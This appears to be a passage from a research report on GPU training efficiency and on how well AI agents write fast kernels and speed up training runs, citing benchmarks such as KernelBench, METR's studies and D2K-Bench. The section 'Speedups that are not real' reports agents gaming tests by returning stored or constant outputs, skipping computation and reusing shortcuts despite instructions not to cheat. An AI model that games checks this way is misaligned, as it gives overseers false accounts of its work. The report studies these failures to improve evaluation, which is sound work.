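Failures and restarts cause further losses, which MFU in steady running excludes. SemiAnalysis treats downtime and the engineering time it takes up as a main factor in comparing the H100 with the newer GB200. Beam's goodput averaged 77% over the whole run and was 92% late in the run. If Reflection had kept it at 92% throughout, the run would have gone about 1.2 times as fast.

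### A budget for a run at 40% MFU

The losses multiply, because each one takes a share of the speed that the others leave. Suppose that a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model in BF16 on a few thousand H100s at an MFU of 40%. The losses might look like this:

| Loss | Speed kept | MFU after this loss | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power limits and the best available matrix kernels | 80% | 80% | Physical |
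| Awkward matrix shapes | 90% | 72% | Partly recoverable |
| Operations limited by memory | 85% | 61% | Partly recoverable |
| Recomputation | 95% | 58% | Recoverable |
| Communication that computation doesn't hide | 88% | 51% | Recoverable |
| Pipeline bubble | 90% | 46% | Partly recoverable |
| Uneven expert load | 92% | 42% | Partly recoverable |
| Slow chips | 95% | 40% | Partly recoverable |

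The 80% is the measured ceiling for the H100, a limit that is mostly physical. The 85% is the speed that would remain if additions and similar steps took 15% of the time, as in Lambda's first profile. The other factors are guesses at realistic values.

Removing both fully recoverable losses would raise MFU from 40% to 48%, a speedup of 1.2 times. Also halving every partly recoverable loss would raise it to 63%, a speedup of about 1.6 times. So 1.2 to 1.6 times is a reasonable range for the largest speedup software could plausibly bring to this run. Removing every loss except the physical one would double the speed. Dividing 100% by the MFU gives a speedup of 2.5 times, but software can't achieve that on these chips in BF16.

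Even 1.6 may be too high, because the losses aren't independent. Suppose a transfer takes 9 milliseconds and the software hides it behind 10 milliseconds of computation. If a better kernel cuts the computation to 8 milliseconds, the step takes 9 because it has to wait for the transfer, so half of the saving is lost. Avoiding recomputation and shortening the bubble both need memory, so a developer may have to choose between them. Chips that spend less time idle also draw more power, which can slow their clocks.

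The range could be too low for a badly tuned run. Lambda's gain on the 70-billion-parameter model was 2.1 times because the starting point was so poor. The evidence for well-tuned runs fits the budget better. The rough estimate for DeepSeek-V3 was 1.35 times, excluding unexplained losses.

Costello's estimate is near the top of the range. He recommends replacing automatic differentiation with hand-written code (worth 10%), fusing operations (10%), scheduling communication by hand (10%), delaying weight-gradient computation so that it runs during a data transfer (5%) and avoiding tensor parallelism (10%). Together these gains would multiply throughput by about 1.5. He sells software built this way, so he has a reason to be optimistic. He also admits that the method makes code hard to modify and is bad advice for the average researcher. This may explain why many developers don't pursue such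 gains, and automated tools could change that if they make code easy to rewrite.

### Immature software on AMD's chips

AMD's MI355X has a higher peak BF16 speed than NVIDIA's B200 and the same memory bandwidth. Hu and colleagues argue that AI developers get little of this speed because AMD's software is immature. While building HipKittens, a library for writing fast kernels on AMD's chips, they found several reasons for the shortfall.

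A standard technique for NVIDIA's chips works badly on AMD's. Fast NVIDIA kernels often divide their threads into producers, which fetch data, and consumers, which multiply it. Each thread needs registers, the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. NVIDIA's chips can pass spare registers from producers to consumers, but AMD's MI355X gives every thread an equal, fixed share. The producers hold registers they don't need, so the consumers have to work on smaller pieces of the matrix, which requires fetching more data for the same arithmetic. A matrix multiplication ran at 893 TFLOP/s with four producers and eight consumers, and at 1,605 TFLOP/s with no producers and larger pieces.

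The order of the work also affected speed. The MI355X consists of eight smaller chips, each with its own cache, plus a larger cache that they all share. Assigning pieces of a large matrix multiplication row by row gave 900 TFLOP/s, while an order that let neighbouring pieces reuse data in both kinds of cache gave 1,068 TFLOP/s. On a smaller matrix, ordering the work for the chips' own caches alone made the kernel slower than the row-by-row order, so the improvement wasn't obvious in advance.

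HipKittens' largest speedup was in the backward pass of one kind of attention. Fairly simple code ran 1.8 times as fast as AMD's best existing kernel, and a more intricate version ran 2.3 times as fast. To reach these speeds, the team had to work out undocumented details of the chip's memory instructions and bypass a compiler that couldn't use some of the registers properly.

This is a clear case of software leaving hardware underused, and people closed the gap without changing the chip. But it is a poor guide to large runs on NVIDIA's chips, where specialists have worked on the main kernels for years. Hu and colleagues got their best matrix multiplication result on the B200 from NVIDIA's own library. Developers who train on AMD's chips probably have more to gain.

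### Vendors' claims of 60–80%

Several companies claim utilisation far above 40%. Lowman and colleagues report 50–60% for three dense Llama 3.1 models on 8 to 128 Blackwell GPUs. Only the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters on eight GPUs, reached 60%, and only with long sequences. Costello says that Ceramic has demonstrated more than 80% on B200s. He relies on Ceramic's own tests, which used the same small model on eight GPUs. Lambda supplied the GPUs and published the results. In these tests, MFU rose from 53% with sequences of 2,048 tokens to 85% with 32,768.

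Much of the increase with sequence length comes from how both companies count FLOPs. Lambda's formula includes the full attention term, although a language model needs only half of it. Counting half would reduce Lambda's 60% at a sequence length of 32,768 to about 44%. Ceramic's published FLOPs per token imply an attention term about five sixths of the full one. Counting half of the full term would reduce Ceramic's 85% to about 68%.

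The lower number is more plausible because an MFU of 85% would exceed the 71% of peak that Hu and colleagues measured for pure matrix multiplication on the same kind of chip, and no BF16 training run should beat that by much. Ceramic's published results don't give the number format, and using FP8 while dividing by the BF16 peak could also explain such a result. Even 68% would be impressive, although high utilisation is easier to reach with eight GPUs in one machine, which have no slow network between them, and a model that has no experts to balance.

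Costello also reports Elon Musk's claim that a new in-house training system could be more than ten times as fast as JAX, Google's machine-learning framework, in large runs. Costello replies that this would require the current software to run below 8% MFU, but the leaked figure for xAI was 11%. If that figure describes a single BF16 run, raising it to 71% of peak would make the run about 6.5 times as fast. A tenfold gain would need something besides better utilisation, such as a lower-precision format.

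### A ceiling that moves

Lower-precision formats raise a chip's peak throughput, but training usually speeds up by less, so a larger share of the peak goes unused. The B200's peak is about 2,200 TFLOP/s in BF16, 4,500 in 8-bit formats and 9,000 in 4-bit formats, but its memory bandwidth is the same in all of them. In Lambda's second profile, matrix multiplication took 69% of the step. If FP8 made the multiplications twice as fast and changed nothing else, training would speed up by about 1.5 times, while utilisation measured against the doubled peak would fall by about a quarter.

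Model design also affects the maximum achievable throughput. When a chip sends a token to an expert on another chip, the traffic is proportional to the model's width, while the arithmetic is proportional to that width multiplied by the expert's inner width. A wider expert therefore does more computation for the same traffic. Costello estimates that the two take equal time at an inner width of about 2,000, and that below this no kernel can fully hide the communication. Only the model's designers can avoid that loss, and they also have to consider how well the model learns.

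New hardware can make earlier tuning useless or harmful, as happened with the A100 settings on Lambda's B200s. Engineers may also have little information to start from. In *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, Chen and Patel (2026) call Blackwell one of the largest changes to NVIDIA's chip design in a generation, and note that the company never published a detailed description of it. SemiAnalysis, where they write, spent months of engineering time measuring how the chip's basic instructions behave.

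## What automated systems achieve on single kernels

Several groups have tested how well AI systems can write fast kernels, and the speedups depend heavily on what the kernels are compared with. In an October 2026 test, kernels by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were on average about 48 times as fast as plain PyTorch programs for the same tasks, but only about 15% faster than kernels by human experts.

### From a profile to a faster kernel

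Most systems repeat the same loop, and Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AutoKernel*, describe one of the simplest versions. Their software first runs a whole model and records how much time each kernel takes. It then works on the kernels in order of how much the model would gain. Making a kernel 1.5 times as fast speeds up the model by 25% if the kernel takes 60% of the time, but by less than 2% if it takes 5%. For each kernel, an agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) goes through these steps:

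1. The agent proposes a change, such as cutting the matrices into blocks of a different size.
2. The software compiles the new code and compares its outputs with those of a slow but trusted reference program.
3. If the outputs match, the software times the new version.
4. If the new version is more than 1% faster than the best so far, it becomes the new starting point. If not, the software restores the previous version.

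A round takes about 90 seconds, divided equally among checking, timing and the agent's own work, so a ten-hour night allows 300 to 400 rounds. The software moves on to the next kernel after five failures in a row, after two hours, or once the kernel has doubled its speed or reached 90% of the chip's peak.

An agent can spend much more time testing kernels than thinking about them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of 40 attempts at one task in which compiling, running and profiling took 79% of the time. The NVIDIA team tried two ways to waste fewer attempts. One was a small programming language in which the agent describes a kernel in 10 to 20 lines. A compiler fills in the details and rejects impossible combinations before testing.

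The other was "speed-of-light" guidance, which gives the agent the shortest possible time for the task according to the roofline model. An agent whose kernel takes ten times that long should consider a radical redesign, while one within 25% of the limit may do better to move on to another task. Hari and colleagues replayed the logs of finished runs with rules that stopped work on a task when its kernel was near the limit or had stopped improving. The best rules would have saved 19–43% of the tokens while keeping at least 95% of the average speedup.

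Kernel optimisation gives an agent clearer feedback than most programming tasks. Automatic tests can pick out the best of many attempts, and profilers can show, for example, that a kernel spends most of its time waiting for memory. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the post that introduced the field's standard benchmark, cites an experiment on software bugs in which making many attempts raised the share of problems a model solved from 15.9% with one attempt each to 56% with 250.

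Clear feedback also suits reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. The measured speedup can serve as the score, with zero for wrong outputs. Jaber and Jaber cite CUDA Agent, a system trained this way, which beat PyTorch's compiler on every task in KernelBench's first two levels and on 92% of those in the third. But such training rewards anything that raises the score, including tricks that exploit mistakes in the test.

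### KernelBench and METR's 2025 study

KernelBench has 250 main tasks, each a short PyTorch program that a model has to replace with faster code. Of these, 100 are single operations, such as one matrix multiplication, 100 are short sequences of operations that one fused kernel could handle, and 50 are complete networks, many from the 2010s. The lab added 20 harder tasks that require changes to a large software library, but published no results for them. All the tasks cover only the forward pass. A kernel counts as correct if its outputs match the original program's to within a tolerance of 0.01 on five sets of random inputs, all of the same shape.

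The speedup is the running time of the original program (the baseline) divided by that of the new kernel. Researchers often summarise results with a measure called fast_p, the share of all tasks on which a model's kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. If a model writes correct kernels for 80 out of 100 tasks, and 30 of those kernels are faster than the baseline, including 10 that are more than twice as fast, its fast_1 is 30% and its fast_2 is 10%.

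Early results were poor and are now mainly of historical interest. Jaber and Jaber report that even the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of tasks when given one attempt at each.

One of the early successes shows how benchmark results can overstate a model's ability. Several models got a speedup of more than 12 times on a task that multiplies a diagonal matrix, in which all the numbers off the diagonal are zero, by another matrix. The PyTorch program built the whole diagonal matrix, including the zeros, and did a full multiplication. The models' kernels multiplied each row of the second matrix by one number. A programmer could have got most of the speedup by changing one line of the PyTorch code.

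METR repeated the exercise in February 2025 with better tasks and more effort. It removed 45 of the 250 tasks, mostly because their outputs were so close to zero, so uniform or so insensitive to the input that a wrong kernel could pass. It added 14 tasks from more recent models, five of them from DeepSeek-V3, scaled down to fit on one H100. Most of the models it tested made 300 attempts at each task.

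The average speedup was 1.81× with OpenAI's o3-mini, and 2.01× when METR took the fastest kernel that any model wrote for each task. The original KernelBench results came to 1.05× under the same scoring. METR used the original program wherever every attempt was slower, so no task scored below 1×.

The work was cheap for kernel engineering. METR spent up to $35 per agent, compared with less than $1 per problem in the original evaluation. Speeds were still rising after 200 to 300 attempts. METR calculated that optimising a program with o3-mini pays for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on an H100. A speedup of 1.81× would cut those 27 hours to about 15, saving 12 GPU-hours.

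METR warned against drawing strong conclusions about leading developers from these figures. Its baseline was naive PyTorch code, not expert kernels. The tasks left out the backward pass and communication between chips, and no human engineers attempted them for comparison. The agents' kernels were never as sophisticated as the best open-source work, and the agents failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints. METR thought it unlikely that an agent of this design could ever write such a kernel, and staff at leading laboratories agreed privately that the agents' work did not come close to improving on the laboratories' own.

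### How the baseline sets the headline

Researchers compare a new kernel with four main reference points: uncompiled PyTorch, which runs operations one after another, usually with a separate kernel for each; compiled PyTorch, which can fuse some of those operations automatically; expert libraries, whose kernels specialists have tuned by hand; and the physical limit, which is the roofline minimum for the chip.

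Jaber and Jaber timed the same kernels against several of these baselines on an H100. The table gives their results for two operations on 8,192 by 8,192 matrices. One of the operations, RMSNorm, is a normalisation step.

| Baseline | Speed of the RMSNorm kernel | Speed of the matrix multiplication kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompiled PyTorch | 5.29× | 0.29× |
| Compiled PyTorch | 2.83× | 0.33× |
| Physical limit | 0.83× | 0.19× |

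The RMSNorm kernel is five times as fast as PyTorch, but it could be sped up by only another factor of 1.2. The matrix multiplication kernel is much slower than uncompiled PyTorch, because PyTorch calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's expert-written library, for this operation. PyTorch is therefore a weak baseline for some operations but a very strong one for matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all the arithmetic in training.

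These kernels are also the starting points that AutoKernel supplies, rather than kernels written by the agent. Jaber and Jaber give no matching figures for the versions the search produced from them. They report that a kernel from an overnight search came first in a public contest to sum a list of numbers on a B200. It beat the runner-up by 0.4%, which suggests that both were close to the limit.

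Hari and colleagues compared much larger speedups with the physical limit. They used 59 KernelBench tasks and allowed 40 attempts at each.

| Model | Low-level code | With the small language | With the language and speed-of-light guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40× | 1.27× | 1.56× |
| GPT-5 | 0.86× | 1.69× | 2.07× |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04× | 2.85× | 2.79× |

Writing low-level code, GPT-5-mini produced correct kernels for 52 of the 59 tasks, but only 13 were faster than PyTorch. Better tools helped the weaker models about as much as switching to the next stronger model. Guidance did not improve GPT-5.2's results once it had the small programming language, perhaps because it already planned well on its own.

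The fastest kernels from all the experiments together averaged a 3.91× speedup, about half the physical limit, which averaged 7.46×. Part of this speedup came from the agents switching KernelBench's 32-bit programs to 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster. A developer that already trains in BF16 or FP8 has most of the gain from that switch.

The method of averaging can matter even more than the baseline. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that an agent's kernels for KernelBench's second level, run on A100 chips, had an arithmetic mean speedup of 22.2× and a geometric mean speedup of 2.7×. Only 39% of the kernels were more than twice as fast as PyTorch, so a few very large speedups must account for most of the arithmetic mean.

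If nine of ten kernels are twice as fast as the baseline and the tenth is 200 times as fast, the arithmetic mean speedup is 21.8 and the geometric mean is 3.2. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten speedups, which limits the influence of a single outlier. METR, Hari and colleagues, and most other careful studies use the geometric mean.

### Agents against human experts

For training runs that specialists have already tuned, the most important comparison is with expert kernels. *D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for the newest models. It uses 26 tasks from widely used software for running and training language models, each with a fast expert implementation. Five models each had 350 turns per task on B200 chips. Each model did the tasks once unaided and once with written advice on the experts' design, but was never given the experts'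 code.

Li and colleagues score every kernel relative to the first correct version that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote for the same task. Dividing a kernel's score by another baseline's score shows how the two compare.

| Kernels | Relative to plain PyTorch | Relative to the first correct AI version | Relative to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct version (Claude Fable 5) | 18× | 1.00× | 0.43× |
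| Human experts | 42× | 2.33× | 1.00× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unaided | 23× | 1.31× | 0.56× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with advice | 36× | 2.01× | 0.86× |
| Claude Opus 4.8, unaided | 25× | 1.38× | 0.59× |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with advice | 41× | 2.31× | 0.99× |
| GPT-6 Astra, unaided | 48× | 2.68× | 1.15× |
| GPT-6 Astra, with advice | 59× | 3.33× | 1.43× |

The figures relative to PyTorch are so high partly because Li and colleagues chose tasks on which experts had found a way to avoid much of the computation that a straightforward implementation would do. The two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, did worse than the three in the table, and each failed four or five tasks without advice. Running Claude Opus 4.8 unaided cost about $24 per task at standard prices, less than the most that METR's agents spent in 2025.

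GPT-6 Astra's lead over the experts probably overstates its advantage in practice. Each expert implementation has to handle every configuration of its task, whereas the instructions for at least one task allowed the agents to write a specialised kernel for each listed matrix shape. Specialised code is often faster than general code. Some of that advantage would carry over to a large training run, which repeats the same shapes millions of times. The agents also had a disadvantage, because they had to write in Triton, a kernel language that gives less control over the hardware than NVIDIA's own language, CUDA.

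That task is the main calculation in Muon, an optimiser for training. The obvious program applies five updates to a matrix of, for example, 4,096 by 11,008 numbers, and each update needs two multiplications that involve the whole matrix. The experts' advice included doing most of the updating on a smaller square matrix, 4,096 by 4,096, and applying the combined result to the large one only twice. This reduces the large multiplications from ten to four but requires more small ones.

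Most of GPT-6 Astra's gain from the advice came from algorithmic ideas like this one, so even the best model misses some good designs that it can implement. The other two models in the table gained more from advice on low-level techniques than from advice on where to keep data.

The attention step is perhaps the hardest test, because experts have rewritten FlashAttention for every recent generation of NVIDIA's chips. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Ask, Don't Equip* that their agent, KernelSeek, produced attention kernels 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 on the H100's generation of chips and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell. On a set of input shapes from production systems, the kernels were only 1.10 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. The team made these measurements itself, but it has released the kernels and session records. If the results are correct,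 agents have improved a lot since METR's, which could not adapt FlashAttention-2.

People guided KernelSeek with 162 messages over 16 sessions, during which it made about 11,500 tool calls. Most of the messages were a sentence or two long, and none contained code. People typically asked whether an improvement was only measurement noise, or whether a limit that the agent had claimed came from the hardware or from its own design. Oliaro and colleagues say that every large gain followed a question that made the agent look at a different part of the system or reconsider such a limit.

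The same team had earlier built an agent that ran without human help, with a profiler that identified bottlenecks, a store of past lessons and access to documentation. After 62 hours and $660, its kernels had reached half of FlashAttention-3's speed, while KernelSeek reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same 26 configurations. The comparison covers only one run of each agent, and the team built both and argues for one of them, but it suggests that in 2026 an agent could still need an experienced person to keep it from stopping early or repeating itself. The team has since turned the most useful questions into a checklist for the agent.

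KernelSeek's kernels cover only the forward pass, and none of D2K-Bench's four task categories is ordinary matrix multiplication. Together, the two papers support gains of about 10–50% over expert kernels for some operations, though gains at the top of that range require human advice.

### Speedups that are not real

Some kernels are fast because they don't do the full computation. A kernel may return a stored answer, leave out a step whose effect is too small for the test to detect, or process only part of its input. Others replace a complicated function with a simple formula that is accurate only for the test inputs. Timing errors can also make a kernel appear faster than it is. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks at once, and if a kernel runs in one queue while the timer measures another, the timer may stop before the kernel has finished.

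Sometimes the task itself is flawed. One KernelBench problem performs a large matrix multiplication before subtracting from each number the average of a group containing only that number. The result is zero for any input, so a kernel that writes zeros passes without multiplying anything. Hari and colleagues excluded this task, but their agents found less obvious shortcuts in others.

Such shortcuts can greatly increase the reported speedup. With the small language, GPT-5.2's average speedup was 2.85× after Hari and colleagues removed invalid kernels, and would have been 5.34× without that step. GPT-5-mini's would have risen from 1.27× to 2.28×, mostly because it had combined existing library operations instead of writing a kernel. Combining operations can be a good way to speed up a program, but it isn't what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

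Stronger models found cleverer shortcuts. Reviewers flagged GPT-5.2's kernels for constant or stored outputs more than 100 times in each experimental set-up, but rarely flagged the weaker models' kernels for this. Once an agent had found a shortcut, it tended to reuse it in later attempts. Instructions not to cheat did not reliably prevent cheating. In one set-up with GPT-5-mini, they cut attempts that relied only on library calls from 345 to 51, but other kinds of cheating rose from 50 attempts to 95.

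Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, recommends comparing every result with the physical limit. For example, an H100 needs at least 139 microseconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 BF16 matrices, so a kernel that seems to take 50 must be wrong or badly timed. *AutoKernel* includes a result that fails this test, a user's report of a 4-bit matrix multiplication running at 2,898 TFLOP/s on an H100. The chip's peak is 1,978 TFLOP/s in FP8 and no higher for 4-bit numbers. Perhaps the timing was wrong, or the user had a different chip.

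A limit of this kind can't catch everything, because most of the invalid kernels that Hari and colleagues found were not fast enough to break it. It can also flag honest work. Some of the Muon kernels in D2K-Bench ran faster than the supposed minimum because they did less arithmetic than the PyTorch program from which Li and colleagues had calculated it. Researchers therefore combine several checks:

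| Problem | Check | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Code that works only for one shape | 8 to 10 shapes, plus awkward sizes such as 1,023 | Jaber and Jaber |
| Code that suits one kind of random input | Inputs from several distributions | Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab |
| Outputs stored from an earlier run | Repeated runs on new inputs | Li and colleagues |
| Results that vary by chance | Three runs with identical outputs | Jaber and Jaber |
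| Skipped work | A language model that reads the code alongside a description of the necessary work | Hari and colleagues |
| Library calls instead of a new kernel | Inspection of the code or of the kernels that actually run | Li and colleagues, Hari and colleagues |
| Tasks too short to time | Tasks that last 1 to 15 milliseconds | Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab |

The last problem affected dozens of KernelBench's original tasks. They took only microseconds on an H100, so much of the measured time was spent starting the kernel, and the results were a poor measure of the kernel's quality. The lab enlarged one of the simplest tasks until it took more than 500 times as long.

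Tests hidden from the agent are the most direct protection against code that suits only the published settings. Li and colleagues list newer benchmarks that include such tests, such as KernelBench-Verified. Their own benchmark relies partly on manual review, and the Stanford lab recommends that people read any kernel with a very high score.

Language models can help with that review but also make mistakes. Oliaro and colleagues once let a model decide whether KernelSeek had met its goal, and the model accepted a claim of success that a person later overturned. Numerical accuracy is even harder to judge on a single kernel. METR points out that developers also look at the whole model's performance and training stability, which an agent can't measure in a 90-second round.

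## How far kernel gains carry over to whole training runs

A faster kernel shortens only the part of a training run that the kernel takes up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of the whole run:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a kernel takes a fraction f of the original running time and is made s times as fast. Its share of the time shrinks from f to f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f, so the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s). Making a kernel 1.5 times as fast gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 1.25× if the kernel takes 60% of the time, and 1 / (0.95 + 0.033), or about 1.02×, if it takes 5%. Jaber and Jaber print 1.03× for the 5% case, which is slightly too high.

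| Kernel's share of the run | Kernel 1.15× as fast | Kernel 1.5× as fast | Kernel 2× as fast | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.03× | 1.05× |
| 20% | 1.03× | 1.07× | 1.11× | 1.25× |
| 60% | 1.08× | 1.25× | 1.43× | 2.50× |

Agents have beaten expert kernels by about 10–50%, but mostly on operations other than ordinary matrix multiplication. In Lambda's tuned training profile, everything except matrix multiplication took 31% of the step. If agents made all of that 10% faster, the step would run 3% faster, and if they made it 50% faster, the step would run 12% faster. Some of the 31% was probably communication, which a better kernel doesn't shorten. These estimates also assume that the parts of a run happen one after another, so the gain can be smaller still when chips compute and communicate at the same time.

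### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

The clearest public claim that AI-written code sped up a frontier training run comes from Google. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and an evolutionary method picks which ones to build on. The agent found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. Google says this made one important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%.

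The two figures imply how much of the run the kernel took up. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves 19% of its own time, so saving 1% overall means it took about 5% of the run. If Google meant that the kernel needed 23% less time, its share was about 4%. The 1% is probably rounded, which widens the range to roughly 3–8%. The speedup can't have applied to all of Gemini's matrix multiplications, because if they took 60% of the run, it would have cut training time by 11%.

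On a three-month run, a 1% saving is about 22 hours and would raise an MFU of 40% to 40.4%. That is worth having at Google's scale, and Google says AlphaEvolve also replaced weeks of expert work on a kernel with days of automated experiments. But even if AlphaEvolve had made this kernel infinitely fast, Gemini's training would have been only about 5% shorter. A larger gain would require similar improvements to many other kernels.

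Both figures are Google's own, and no outsider seems to have checked them. Google Cloud repeats them in its product description. In 2025, Google also reported a speedup of up to 32.5% for a FlashAttention kernel, but didn't say how much this sped up a whole model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent a core part of the company's infrastructure but gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

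The 2026 update includes a much larger gain at the payments firm Klarna, which used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while also improving the model's quality. The quality improvement suggests that Klarna changed the training method as well as the code that runs it, since a faster kernel that computes the same thing would not change the model's quality. Klarna's code may also have had more room for improvement than Google's, which specialists had tuned for years.

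### Kernels inside working models

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with KernelSeek, directly tested how much of a kernel's speedup carries over to a complete model. Five agents rewrote 132 components, ranging from single operations to whole layers, from 11 AI models. The models included language models, image generators, an object detector and a protein-structure predictor. The agents had to beat the kernels that production software already uses on B200 chips. The work took 6,900 agent-hours.

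On isolated components, four of the five agents achieved average speedups between 1.6× and 6.6×, with the largest for whole layers. The researchers then put two sets of each agent's successful kernels back into the models, making 110 trials. Only 22 ran correctly without changes.

After the researchers removed the kernels that broke a model, the average speedup was between 0.96× and 1.25×, depending on the agent. That average weights throughput and response time equally and covers only the models that still worked. Throughput is the relevant measure for a training run, and its best average gain was 1.13×. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed. The largest gains were on other kinds of model, up to 2.2× for the object detector YOLOv10 and 1.7× for the protein model OpenFold3.

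Amdahl's law can't explain all of this shrinkage, because whole layers take up most of a model's running time. If every layer ran several times as fast, the model would too. The researchers lost some of the speedup when they had to remove kernels. Some of the rest probably existed only in the isolated test, because production software already cuts overheads that slow down a layer running by itself.

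Kernels also interfered with one another. Of 71 whole-layer kernels that were correct and fast on their own, 26 gave wrong results when run on top of the same agent's lower-level kernels. One part of YOLOv10 ran 30 times as fast alone but only 7 times as fast in combination. When agents instead wrote the whole-layer kernels on top of their finished lower-level ones, the number of correct whole-layer kernels rose from 45 to 80.

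Conflicts with PyTorch's compiler and crashes on input shapes that the isolated test had not included accounted for 86% of the kernel removals with a known cause. Other kernels passed every isolated check but still ruined the model's output. In one case, an image generator produced only textures.

Scores on isolated kernels can rank agents wrongly. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code matched or beat another system, KDA, on isolated components at every level. But KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models after the removals, while Claude Code's worked in only 6. KDA runs the same Claude model, so its extra reliability came from the planning and review procedure it adds.

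*FastKernels* tests finished models, not training runs. A training run repeats the same tensor shapes for weeks, so a kernel is less likely to receive an unexpected input. But training also adds a backward pass and an optimiser, and a small error in the gradients might harm the model for days before anybody notices. A developer would need strong evidence that a new kernel is safe before using it in a run that costs millions of dollars.

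### Agents on small training runs

Agents have also worked on complete training programs small enough to run hundreds of times. Karpathy set an agent called autoresearch to improve a 12-layer version of nanochat, the model he developed. As Jaber and Jaber describe it, the agent edits a 630-line training script, trains for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the result improves. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, whose benefits added up.

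The changes also worked on a 24-layer model, cutting the time to match GPT-2's test score from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, which makes training 1.12 times as fast, according to Blockchain.News' *Karpathy's Autoresearch Boosts Nanochat Training* (2026), which cites Karpathy's own post. The starting point was already fairly good, since other changes had cut the time by a third within six weeks, from the 3.04 hours on nanochat's leaderboard at the end of January 2026. The software company Apidog lists a later record of 1.65 hours, which it also credits to autoresearch.

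Little of this gain seems to have come from using the chips better. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two of the agent's discoveries, a missing scaling factor in the attention step and a lack of regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme values) on some embeddings. Corrections like these help the model learn more from each training step but leave chip utilisation roughly unchanged.

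The NanoGPT speedrun, in which a model with 124 million parameters trains on eight H100s, offers a longer record. METR counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a speedup of 31 times. A METR researcher sorted them by the origin of their main idea, with help from Claude Code:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7× |
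| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total speedup. Most of the speedup therefore came from adopting known methods, especially in the first 20 records. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released PyTorch tool for attention. New methods became more common later, when contestants had used up most of the existing ones.

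Four of the records are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. One agent fused the steps of a loss calculation into a single kernel, and another improved a kernel's use of memory. A third changed how the chips share the work, and the fourth adjusted the learning rate and found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rates all four as fairly shallow, but recent human records were often shallow too, and four cases are too few to show a difference. Nobody outside the teams knows how many failed attempts preceded these records or how much the people guided the agents.

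METR later removed some of that uncertainty by running agents itself. It gave six models the March 2026 record, a run of about 86 seconds, as a starting point. Each model had 32 H100s for its experiments and could spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use over five days.

To compare agents with people, METR estimated the cost of human progress. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for all the records to get about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. When spending is below an agent's expenditure horizon, the agent gets more improvement from the same money than a person does.

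Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, about $3,300. With that budget, it and a person would each have gained about 1.3%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress during their runs, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. In its final check, METR ran each claimed improvement at least 40 times and found that Opus 4.8's complete solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting code and GPT-5.5's about 1% faster.

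The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gains and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He described most of what the agents tried as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but he liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that loads training text, which was worth about 0.4%. He rejected a trick that stops updating part of the model once the loss is very close to the target, because it suits only this target.

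The horizons depend heavily on METR's guess about human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if 1% of improvement costs a person $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. METR's set-up also wasted money, because experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR argues that cheaper experiments would not have helped the agents get much further, since their progress had slowed sharply. By comparison, all the human work on the speedrun comes to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

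Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on another track of the speedrun, reports similar strengths and weaknesses. Its agents were very good at trying settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to think of new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

Newer models may already do better. Researchers gave three models five attempts each at a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one A100 as fast as possible. The record was 1.98 seconds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat it. Claude Fable 5 cut the time by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds, by training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later. Entrants in other image-training contests had used this technique for years, but apparently nobody had tried it in this one.

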